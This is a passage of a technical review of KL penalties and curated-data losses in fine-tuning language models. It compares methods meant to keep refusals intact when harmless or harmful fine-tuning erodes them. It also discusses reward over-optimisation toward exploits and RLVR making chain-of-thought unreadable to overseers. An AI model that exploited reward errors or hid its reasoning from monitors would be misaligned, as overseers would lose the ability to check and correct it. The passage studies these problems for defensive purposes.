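Adding pretraining text removed most of the regressions and hardly changed the raters' preferences. It helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO scored 13.1 and PPO-ptx scored 15.2.

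Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could reverse the regressions. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without the PTX loss, used GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Results were similar when the reference was the model from the start of reinforcement learning. With a PTX loss, a γ of 20 or more was enough to reverse the regressions at that size.

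The most likely explanation is that the penalty measured divergence only on the reinforcement-learning prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. They mostly asked for writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% of their use was classification and question answering. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on such requests and still get worse at answering questions about a passage. However, the test covered only one small model and two benchmarks, and PPO-ptx had the advantage of two million extra training examples.

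The KL penalty was still necessary with the PTX loss, since people rated the responses poorly at β = 0. They also rated them poorly at β = 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The PTX loss also did not stop erosion completely. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of training for the small model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

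Adding pretraining text also preserved some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, PPO-ptx did worse than PPO in 16 of the appendix's 18 comparisons, which covered three model sizes, three prompts and two scoring methods. Web text repeats many of these misconceptions, so training a model to predict it probably revives them. Staying closer to GPT-3 helped on Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes. The largest PPO model was more one-sided than GPT-3 in choosing between "he" and "she", while PPO-ptx scored almost exactly the same as GPT-3.

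These results concern general language skills, since nobody had selected the text to show good behaviour. They don't show whether a PTX loss on refusals would preserve refusals. InstructGPT's training prioritised helpfulness to the user, and the models usually followed even harmful instructions.

### Hand-selected samples in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a PTX loss computed on hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of random pretraining text. The developers added this loss to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from those samples and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement-learning tasks.

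The choice of samples matters more in this recipe because its regularisation has no fixed reference model. For each response, training minimises

$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the responses to the prompt and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the previous policy, which wrote them. The expression is zero when the log-probability has changed by $(r-\bar r)/\beta$, so each round reweights the previous policy by roughly $e^{r/\beta}$. As with a reference model that is reset every round, total drift has no limit. The PTX loss is then the only part of the objective with a fixed target.

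The developers write that the PTX loss substantially improved performance across a broader range of subjects. Their description of the method includes neither its coefficient nor a comparison run without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Kimi K2's training also used curated prompts without answers. People wrote an initial set of harmful requests on subjects such as violence and fraud, an automated process produced harder variants, and a judge model marked each response as pass or fail. This rewards the policy for refusing in its own words, but the policy can learn only from refusals it already sometimes produces. A PTX loss can teach it refusals that it never produces itself.

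Trainers can also alternate between separate batches of the two kinds of training. With small updates, this has nearly the same effect as adding the losses together. Long separate stages are riskier because the last stage can undo the effects of earlier ones, as when OLMo 3's rate of unsafe answers rose again after SFT.

### An SFT loss as protection against reward errors

Curated answers can also limit reward over-optimisation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive an SFT loss from a worst-case argument about the reward model. Many reward models fit the human comparisons about equally well, and some of them give bad responses high scores. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against an adversarially chosen reward model:

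$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\; L(r) + \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

Here $L(r)$ is the reward model's error in predicting the comparisons, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is an average over baseline responses (such as the answers people preferred), and η sets the degree of pessimism. The adversary must fit the comparisons while rating the policy as low as possible relative to the baseline.

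Three steps turn this into a practical loss:

1. Under mild conditions, the maximisation and the minimisation can change places without affecting the solution.
2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the reweighted reference model $\pi^*$, and the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is $\beta\ln Z$.
3. Writing the reward as $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\ln Z$, as in DPO, cancels $\ln Z$ and turns $L(r)$ into the DPO loss.

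Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\min_{\pi}\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\big[\ln\pi(y|x)\big]$$

The second term is an ordinary SFT loss on the baseline responses.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. In the only training comparison, a is preferred to b. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by giving b no probability, however the rest is divided between a and c. One solution raises the probability of c, the worst response, from 10% in the reference model to 50%. Adding the SFT loss on a moves all the probability to a. Changing DPO's β would not help, because β only changes the size of each example's gradient, while the SFT loss changes its direction.

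In the earlier example of an ordinary answer, a better answer and an exploit, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 chose the exploit 91% of the time. Adding a PTX loss on the better answer, with γ = 1, lowers the exploit's share to 36% and raises the better answer's from 7% to 63%. The loss has this effect because the curated set contains the same prompt.

According to the paper's proof, the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy whose responses the comparisons cover well. The shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and grows with the square of a coefficient that is larger when coverage is worse, so if that coefficient doubles, it takes sixteen times as many comparisons to keep the shortfall the same. The proof assumes that human choices follow the logistic preference model behind DPO, that the true reward is among the reward models under consideration, and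 that the policy uses only responses the reference model could produce.

The coverage condition limits how far the argument extends to other PTX losses. The baseline responses must resemble the compared ones, because the comparisons establish the quality of only those responses. Preferred answers meet that condition, but random pretraining text does not. Liu and colleagues applied the method to the training set-ups of two Zephyr chatbots and report consistently better results than DPO on two chatbot benchmarks, which supports the version with preferred answers.

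### Language drift when only the answer earns a reward

Because RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, nothing in the reward keeps a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, readable, although people may want to read it to check what the model is doing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the language drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

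where $P_{\mathrm{human}}$ is the unknown distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Human language comes first in the divergence, so drift is large when the model has nearly stopped producing things that people would write.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provably allows unlimited drift if a training run is modelled as any sequence of checkpoints whose average reward never falls. One such run mixes the original model with a growing share of a policy that pairs the correct answer with the least human-like chain of thought available. The reward never falls, but the drift grows without limit, though slowly. When the original model makes up only one millionth of the mixture, the drift has risen by at most ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats.

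SFT limits drift because the training examples include the reasoning. As long as the loss on those examples doesn't rise, the model has to keep giving them reasonable probability, and their distance from human language is fixed. This limit is finite but may be enormous, since it is proportional to the largest ratio between the probability of any text in human language and in the training distribution. The two theorems compare worst cases, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular SFT run can drift more than an RLVR run. Lambert describes 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which models trained on several tasks in turn forgot substantially less with reinforcement learning than with SFT.

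By a third theorem, any cap on language drift also lowers the highest achievable reward. The best policy always gives the most likely answer, but human language gives every other answer some probability, so the policy's drift from human language is infinite. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without harming performance at the frontier.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, because the definition counts changes in the answer as well as in the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy copies their reasoning exactly but gives the right answer 99.9999% of the time. Its drift is only 1.06 nats. A cap at that level would lower the reward by one millionth and leave the reasoning unchanged. If people were right only 1% of the time, reaching 99% would take 4.5 nats of drift. Sullivan and Koller reply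 that when human reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, a model that writes the same words before a right answer is using them with a different meaning. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how steep the trade-off is, and they haven't tested it.

They compared RLVR with SFT by training three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five random seeds for each method. To measure readability, they cut each chain of thought at ten points and asked three other models to guess the final answer from the partial reasoning, without showing them the question. The table summarises the difference in correct guesses over all ten points, and a negative figure means that the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

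| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Readability, RLVR minus SFT | Same, with accuracy matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Before training, Qwen already gave a correct first or last answer to about 61% of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, which fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that language drifts when the task is new to the model. For Llama and Gemma, models from different RLVR runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than models from different SFT runs, so each RLVR run seems to have drifted in its own direction.

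The drift was mild. In one problem about a $100 visit to a dog groomer, the RLVR-trained Llama called the $100 the cost of the dog but still reached the right answer. Part of the gap may be stylistic, because the RLVR models often restated the question at length, so a trace cut halfway contained less of the calculation. Three small models and one dataset are also weak evidence about frontier systems.

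Sullivan and Koller reported no test of a KL penalty, and they trained with DAPO, which normally omits it. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests that the penalty would matter. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling. Two chains of thought that both reach the right answer keep their relative probabilities, so the objective gives no advantage to the stranger one. Rescaling divides every probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so language drift can exceed the reference model's by no more than 1/β nats, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 200 nats at β = 0.005.

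A PTX loss on readable reasoning would also restore a limit on drift. The reward can rise by at most 1, so if the sum of the reward and the PTX term never falls below its starting value, the PTX loss can rise by at most 1/γ. The proof for SFT then still works, with a looser bound. This limit holds throughout any run that meets that condition, while the KL penalty's limit holds only at the optimum. Before reaching the optimum, a policy can almost abandon a human way of writing while incurring only a small, capped penalty, as the two-word model did with its refusals.

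## KL penalties when an aligned model is fine-tuned again

Fine-tuning an aligned model can weaken its refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, and later researchers have tried to prevent it with KL penalties.

Fine-tuning can make an aligned model less safe within ten updates. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues and tested it on 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 1.5% of them before training, 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600. Training on database queries did somewhat less damage, and training on school mathematics did very little. A second model, Gemma-1.1-7B, stayed below 3% on all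 three tasks.

The researchers suspect a mismatch in how answers begin. Earlier training had made the assistant assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new examples go straight to the answer. The first updates therefore change the opening tokens abruptly, which may also affect how refusals begin.

### The KL-SFT loss

KL-SFT adds a penalty for leaving the reference model, here the finished assistant, to the ordinary SFT loss. For a task dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ and answers $y$, training minimises

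$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_t \Big[ -\ln \pi(y_t|x,y_{<t}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Both models give a probability to every possible next token, so the trainer can compute the divergence at each position exactly, without the sampling estimators that reinforcement learning needs.

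The KL term is computed on the same examples as the SFT loss, as *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) states for its version. A penalty computed on mathematics examples can therefore protect refusals only indirectly, as in reinforcement learning.

A KL penalty with a small β does little to limit drift when the training examples are consistent. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10%, and every training example uses that token there. Plain SFT pushes the probability towards 100%. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at 99.96% for β = 0.1, at 68% for β = 0.5 and at 33% for β = 2.

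### Fifteen behaviours before and after

Elcock and colleagues compared KL-SFT with plain SFT and RLVR. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on either MATH (competition problems) or TACO (programming tasks). They tested 15 kinds of behaviour in six groups.

| Group | Behaviours tested |
|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests; still refusing when the request is disguised |
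| Factuality | Truthfulness; not inventing facts |
| Stance stability | Keeping the same position when a question is reworded; not flattering the user |
| Social harm | Toxic language; bias and stereotyping |
| Controllability | Accepting correction; describing itself accurately; stated preferences about power, survival, short-term reward and coordinating with other AI systems |
| Instructability | Following explicit instructions |

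A real change can fail to reach statistical significance if the test has too few questions. The researchers therefore used equivalence tests to check whether the data show that a change is smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction. They classified each result as equivalent to the starting model, shifted or indeterminate. The table covers 60 combinations of model and measure, averaged over the two tasks.

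| Training | Mean absolute drift | Equivalent | Shifted | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.96 points | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| RLVR | 1.53 points | 47 | 3 | 10 |

Individual changes under SFT ranged from a 26.0-point fall to an 18.4-point rise. All three shifts under RLVR occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at refusing disguised requests and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

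RLVR trains on the model's own responses, which tends to move it less. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the RLVR runs also used a small KL penalty (β = 0.005) and a lower learning rate, which was a quarter of the SFT rate on mathematics and half on programming. Each combination of model, method and task had only one training run, so the tests account for the limited number of questions but not for differences between random seeds.

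For KL-SFT, Elcock and colleagues varied β on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and split the measures more finely into 112 results.

| β | Mean absolute drift | Equivalent | Shifted | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 points | 33 | 32 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 30 | 33 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 35 | 27 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 46 | 13 | 53 |

The smallest penalty hardly helped, as the 10% example would suggest. At β = 0.5, the average drift halved and the number of shifted results fell from 32 to 13, but the tests confirmed unchanged behaviour in only 46 of the 112 cases. Elcock and colleagues conclude that KL-SFT still preserves behaviour less well than RLVR, although the averages of 2.29 and 1.53 points cover different models and measures.

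The penalty also affected the models' internal activity. For seven concepts, the researchers compared contrasting inputs, such as harmful and harmless requests for refusal, and measured the distance between the average activity each group produced. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts. After Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics training, the refusal distance was 87% of its original value at β = 0.05 and 92% at higher β. A penalty computed only on mathematics can therefore affect the representation of refusal, at least to some extent.

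Across checkpoints, changes in these distances correlated with changes in behaviour, with strengths ranging from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. Some correlations were negative, so a smaller distance doesn't always mean worse behaviour.

The penalty halved the drift but also undid beneficial changes, so the reduction was only partly a gain in safety. The developer gets a model that behaves more like the one already tested, which is much less useful if the original assistant complied with too many harmful requests or refused too many harmless ones.

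### A tighter limit on the first few tokens

A KL penalty also limits what the model can learn about the task. Applying a strong penalty only at the start of an answer, where refusals are decided, can reduce this problem. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of their harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even the base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of the requests when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", compared with 68.6% without that opening.

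They therefore changed the SFT loss to

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln \sigma\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function and each position has its own coefficient $\beta_t$. The effect is easier to see in the gradient. If $r_t$ is the ratio of the policy's probability for the training token to the reference model's, this loss multiplies the token's ordinary SFT gradient by

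$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of fine-tuning, the two models are identical, so $r_t = 1$ and the weight is 1. When a token becomes ten times as likely as it is under the reference model, the weight falls to 0.89 at $\beta_t = 0.1$ and to 0.02 at $\beta_t = 2$, where training on that token almost stops. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

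The loss is derived from KL-regularised reinforcement learning, but it acts differently from the penalty in KL-SFT. The weight is never negative, so the loss can slow the rise in a token's probability but can't bring that probability back down.

The loss also has no effect on the first update, when every weight is 1, so the researchers added a warm-up that gradually raises the learning rate over the first ten updates. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. All the restrained versions include the warm-up.

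| Training | Harmful answers after dialogue training | Summary score | Harmful answers after maths training | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 25.5 | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| SFT | 23.4% | 51.7 | 3.3% | 41.7% |
| SFT with warm-up | 3.8% | 51.9 | 2.9% | 41.6% |
| Tight limit on the first five tokens | 3.2% | 50.1 | 2.0% | 37.4% |
| $\beta_t$ = 0.1 throughout | 3.9% | 51.7 | 4.0% | 39.4% |
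| $\beta_t$ = 0.5 throughout | 3.5% | 49.8 | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| $\beta_t$ = 2 throughout | 2.4% | 42.5 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Strongly constraining every token reduced the model's maths accuracy to far below its level before fine-tuning. Concentrating the constraint on the first five tokens avoided this large drop, but accuracy was still 4.3 points lower than with SFT. On Gemma, the same constraint did not reduce accuracy.

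The warm-up alone achieved nearly all of the safety benefit on these harmless tasks, without reducing accuracy. The main evidence for the token limit therefore comes from stress tests. When the researchers trained Llama entirely on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 89.4% of requests with the warm-up alone and 4.6% with the limit added. A warm-up also doesn't prevent drift in general. Elcock and colleagues used one in all their SFT runs and still measured an average change of nearly 5 points.

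Qi and colleagues also tried to use curated data to make refusals more durable before any task training. They taught Llama to refuse even after a bad start by training it on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests answered by the original model. After later SFT on dialogues, without a warm-up or any other restraint, the harmful rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without this preparation. The preparation slightly lowered the model's win rate on general requests, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It was much less effective in the stress test with only harmful examples, where the harmful rate still reached 55.2%.

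### Restraining a short list of tokens

Refusals also depend on particular words, wherever they appear in an answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, restrict the KL penalty to a small set of these words. Their method, PACT, works as follows:

1. The aligned assistant answers a set of harmful questions. At every position, the trainer compares its next-token probabilities with those of the base model it came from, and averages the difference for each token in the vocabulary.
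2. The trainer keeps the 50 tokens that the assistant favours most. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide".
3. During fine-tuning, the KL term covers only these 50 tokens. It puts the reference model first and gives more weight to the tokens with larger differences.
4. The reference model predicts each next token twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it, and the trainer mixes the two predictions into one target.

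The last step deals with harmful training examples. When the reference model reads a harmful request followed by the start of a compliant answer, it too becomes less likely to produce refusal words, which weakens the target. Removing the request reduces this effect. The weight on the prediction made without the request increases when the policy spreads its probability over more of the 50 tokens than that prediction does. By the paper's formula, this weight stays between 27% and 73% at the start of an answer and then fades.

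To check that the tokens matter, Wang and colleagues raised their probability while the base model wrote its answers. The rate of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, but was 35.0% when they boosted random tokens instead. They used only harmful prompts, so the test doesn't show whether the boosted model would still answer harmless ones.

For the stress test in the table, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles and made a tenth of the training examples harmful. Each row below the one for the whole-vocabulary penalty adds one part of the method.

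| KL term | Task accuracy | Harmful answers on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Only the 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Larger weights for the most important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Target mixed with the no-prompt prediction | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Mixing fades later in the answer | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Penalising the whole vocabulary lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points here, but gave little protection. Limiting the penalty to 50 chosen tokens improved protection by just 4 points. Correcting the reference model's predictions improved it most. A reference target that the harmful text hasn't distorted seems to help more than knowing which tokens matter.

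PACT applies its weights only to the reference model's probabilities, so the penalty isn't zero even when the policy and reference model are identical, and it nudges the policy towards the most heavily weighted tokens. This could explain why training with PACT on entirely harmless news data made the model slightly safer, with harmful answers falling from 7.0% to 6.0%. Plain SFT raised the rate only to 8.0%, so there was little damage to prevent. PACT was also less accurate than SFT, at 88.6% compared with 90.9%, which makes it a poor trade-off on this data.

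The first-five-token limit did much worse in these stress tests than in the original tests. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a tenth of the data harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 80.0% of requests under that limit, against 29.5% under PACT. Accuracy stayed near its starting level, at 56.0%, under the limit but reached 80.9% under PACT. The limit may have done worse partly because it only slows change, and each of these runs took about 7,500 updates, compared with about 50 in Qi and colleagues' test on 100 harmful examples. The models and test requests also differed, which may also explain some of the difference.

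### A penalty that rises with predicted harm

Goel and colleagues keep the full KL penalty but change its strength during training. A safety critic, a separate classifier or language model, gives each training step a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1. The loss for that step is

$$L_t = (1-\beta_t)\,L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \beta_t\, L_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t$$

The SFT loss has nine times the weight of the penalty when the critic predicts no harm, and this ratio is reversed when it predicts certain harm. The model can therefore learn freely from safe examples but learns very little from dangerous ones.

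The paper tests two critics. One is a linear classifier that takes as input the reference model's internal activity at the end of a prompt. The other is a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which rates answers from both the reference model and the policy on a five-point scale. The classifier adds almost no training time, while the language model adds about 18%.

Goel and colleagues trained five assistants on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and measured accuracy and harmful answers.

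| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, adaptive β | Harmful before | Harmful, SFT | Harmful, adaptive β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 86.7% | 65.8% | 69.6% | 1.4% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 0.3% | 12.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.6% | 62.8% | 65.5% | 5.0% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.2% | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.1% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
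| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.7% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 8.7% | 14.0% | 13.3% |

SFT lowered accuracy on the training task in four of the five models, and adding the KL penalty improved on SFT in all four. These models' own way of solving the problems was apparently better than the solutions in the dataset, so staying close to the original model helped. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at only 25.5% and had much more to learn from the dataset, which is probably why the penalty reduced its accuracy. The effect of a KL penalty on accuracy thus depends on whether the training answers are better than what the model would already write.

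The protection was uneven, and Phi still gave harmful answers to 19.0% of requests. The changing β may also have contributed little to the benefit. A critic has almost nothing to detect in harmless mathematics, so β probably stayed near its minimum of 0.1, and a fixed penalty of that size might have done as well. In stress tests with only harmful data, the critic should report high risk throughout, so β should stay high. A fixed penalty weight of 0.9 in those tests left harmful rates of 9.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, practically the same as the adaptive method's 9.1% and 6.7%.

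A changing β should matter most when the data are mixed. Goel and colleagues added between 1% and 9% harmful examples to a general instruction set. Plain SFT on this data produced harmful response rates of 63% to 95%. The adaptive method produced rates of 1% to 9%, usually with a slightly lower win rate on ordinary requests. The experiment included the first-five-token limit for comparison but no fixed KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

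A critic that screens for harmful requests can't raise β in response to the drift that Elcock and colleagues measured, because that drift came from harmless data. It could also miss the kind of subtly flawed examples that produce emergent misalignment.

In SFT, unlike in reinforcement learning, the training texts never change, so Goel and colleagues can compute the reference model's outputs for the KL penalty once and store them. With the language-model critic, this cut peak memory from twice that of plain SFT to 1.05 times. However, the stored outputs for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens can take up nearly 80 gigabytes. The paper's description of this version also puts the reference model first in the KL divergence, whereas its main definition puts the policy first, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between them.

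### Measuring KL on curated prompts

None of these refinements changes where the penalty looks, since they all compute it on the task data. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute it on curated alignment prompts instead, which directly combines the two safeguards. The curated prompts determine which behaviour to protect, and the reference model's own output probabilities are the target. If $S$ is the curated set, the safety loss is

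$$L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim S}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x')\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

Because the reference model comes first, the loss grows sharply if the policy abandons the usual opening of a refusal.

SafeGrad also prevents the task from working directly against this loss. At each update, the trainer computes one gradient, $g_{\mathrm{task}}$, from a batch of task examples and another, $g_{\mathrm{safe}}$, from a batch of curated prompts. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task would make safety worse. The trainer then removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

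$$g'_{\mathrm{task}} = g_{\mathrm{task}} - \frac{g_{\mathrm{task}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{safe}}}{\|g_{\mathrm{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\mathrm{safe}}$$

Suppose the task gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, so the correction removes the −1 and leaves (3, 0). The trainer then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a coefficient ρ, and updates the weights. With ρ = 1 the combined gradient is (3, 2), compared with (3, 1) without the correction.

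Yi and colleagues tested the method with 100 curated prompts on training sets of 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. The table shows the results for Gemma-3-4B on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Bianchi and colleagues used the approach of mixing in curated examples.

| Method | Harmful answers, 5% harmful data | Harmful answers, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
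|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Mixing in curated examples | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Simple mixing worked as well as SafeGrad when 5% of the data were harmful, but SafeGrad did better as that share grew. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The KL target worked better than the usual SFT loss on written refusals when the curated set was small. With ten curated prompts, SafeGrad's harmful rate was 4.6% using KL and 31.5% using the SFT loss, which needed at least 100 examples to reach a similar rate. A written answer specifies only which token should come next, whereas the reference model's probabilities also show how acceptable every alternative is.

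The gradient correction's contribution is less clear. With 20% harmful data, the harmful rate was 32.7% with mixing and 11.7% with SafeGrad using the ordinary SFT loss on curated answers. Some of this improvement may come from greater exposure to curated examples. SafeGrad uses a full batch of them in every update, while mixing 100 of them into 1,000 task examples makes them about a tenth of the data. Yi and colleagues' ablations don't include the KL loss without the correction.

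The correction should do very little on harmless data. When the training set contained no harmful examples, the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.02, so they didn't conflict. At 25% harmful data it was −0.05, so the correction removed a component only about 5% as long as the task gradient. This also helps to explain why the method reduced task accuracy so little.

For ordinary task training, SafeGrad amounts to SFT with a KL penalty on curated prompts. Yi and colleagues report harmful rates only for training sets that contained harmful data, so their results don't establish how well this penalty protects refusals when the training data is harmless. Jung and colleagues ran a medical experiment that is closer to that case, using a KL penalty on separate reference data, but they did not test refusals.

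The method still depends on which behaviours the curated prompts cover, and unlike training on written refusals, it can't correct the reference model's faults. Yi and colleagues used only harmful requests as curated prompts and didn't measure over-refusal. Adding ordinary requests, or prompts that test truthfulness and instruction-following, would extend the penalty to more of the behaviours that Elcock and colleagues saw change. SafeGrad with KL also used nearly four times as many gigabyte-hours of GPU memory as plain SFT.

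## Whether KL distance measures the drift that matters

A KL penalty limits how much a model changes, but developers care about what it forgets. Two groups have tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. One found a very close relationship and the other a loose one.

### Forgetting and KL on the new task

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either SFT or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, programming and truthfulness. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. The best predictor of forgetting was KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) on the new task's prompts, which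 developers can measure without data from the old tasks.

Training language models took too much compute for the number of runs the researchers wanted, so they also trained a small image classifier. Its task was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so for a picture of a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task together with recognising items of clothing. The researchers then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96) across both SFT and reinforcement learning. In the language models, a similar curve explained 71%.

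The policy-first KL divergence that RLHF normally penalises did almost as well in the classifier, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights or internal activations had moved had $R^2$ values of only 0.34 to 0.58.

The digit task also shows that equally good solutions can lie at different distances from the original network. Suppose the original network gives each of the five correct answers a probability of 18% and spreads the other 10% over wrong ones. A network that always answers "0" does the task perfectly and has a policy-first divergence of ln(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats. A network that answers "0" half the time and "4" the other half is also perfect, but its divergence is 1.02 nats. The closest perfect network gives each of the five answers a probability of 20% and has a divergence of 0.11 nats.

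The policy that always answers correctly with the smallest KL divergence from the original model keeps that model's relative probabilities for the correct answers and gives incorrect answers zero probability. Its divergence is −ln *s*, where *s* is the original model's chance of answering correctly. Perfect accuracy therefore requires a divergence of at least 0.69 nats on a question the original model gets right half the time, and at least 4.61 nats on one it gets right 1% of the time.

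When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the classifier with SFT on labels drawn from this closest distribution, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. The algorithm therefore seems to matter less than the distribution it leads to.

Reinforcement learning tends to end at a policy close to the starting one because it trains on responses that the current policy already produces. The researchers prove that it converges to the closest perfect policy under idealised conditions, which they note real networks don't generally meet. They also compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions. The two that trained the model on its own current responses caused little forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong answers, while the two that used fixed data caused more.

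The researchers can't yet explain why divergence on one task predicts losses on others. They also didn't test refusals, so the law concerns skills and knowledge more than safety.

### A looser relationship across models and tasks

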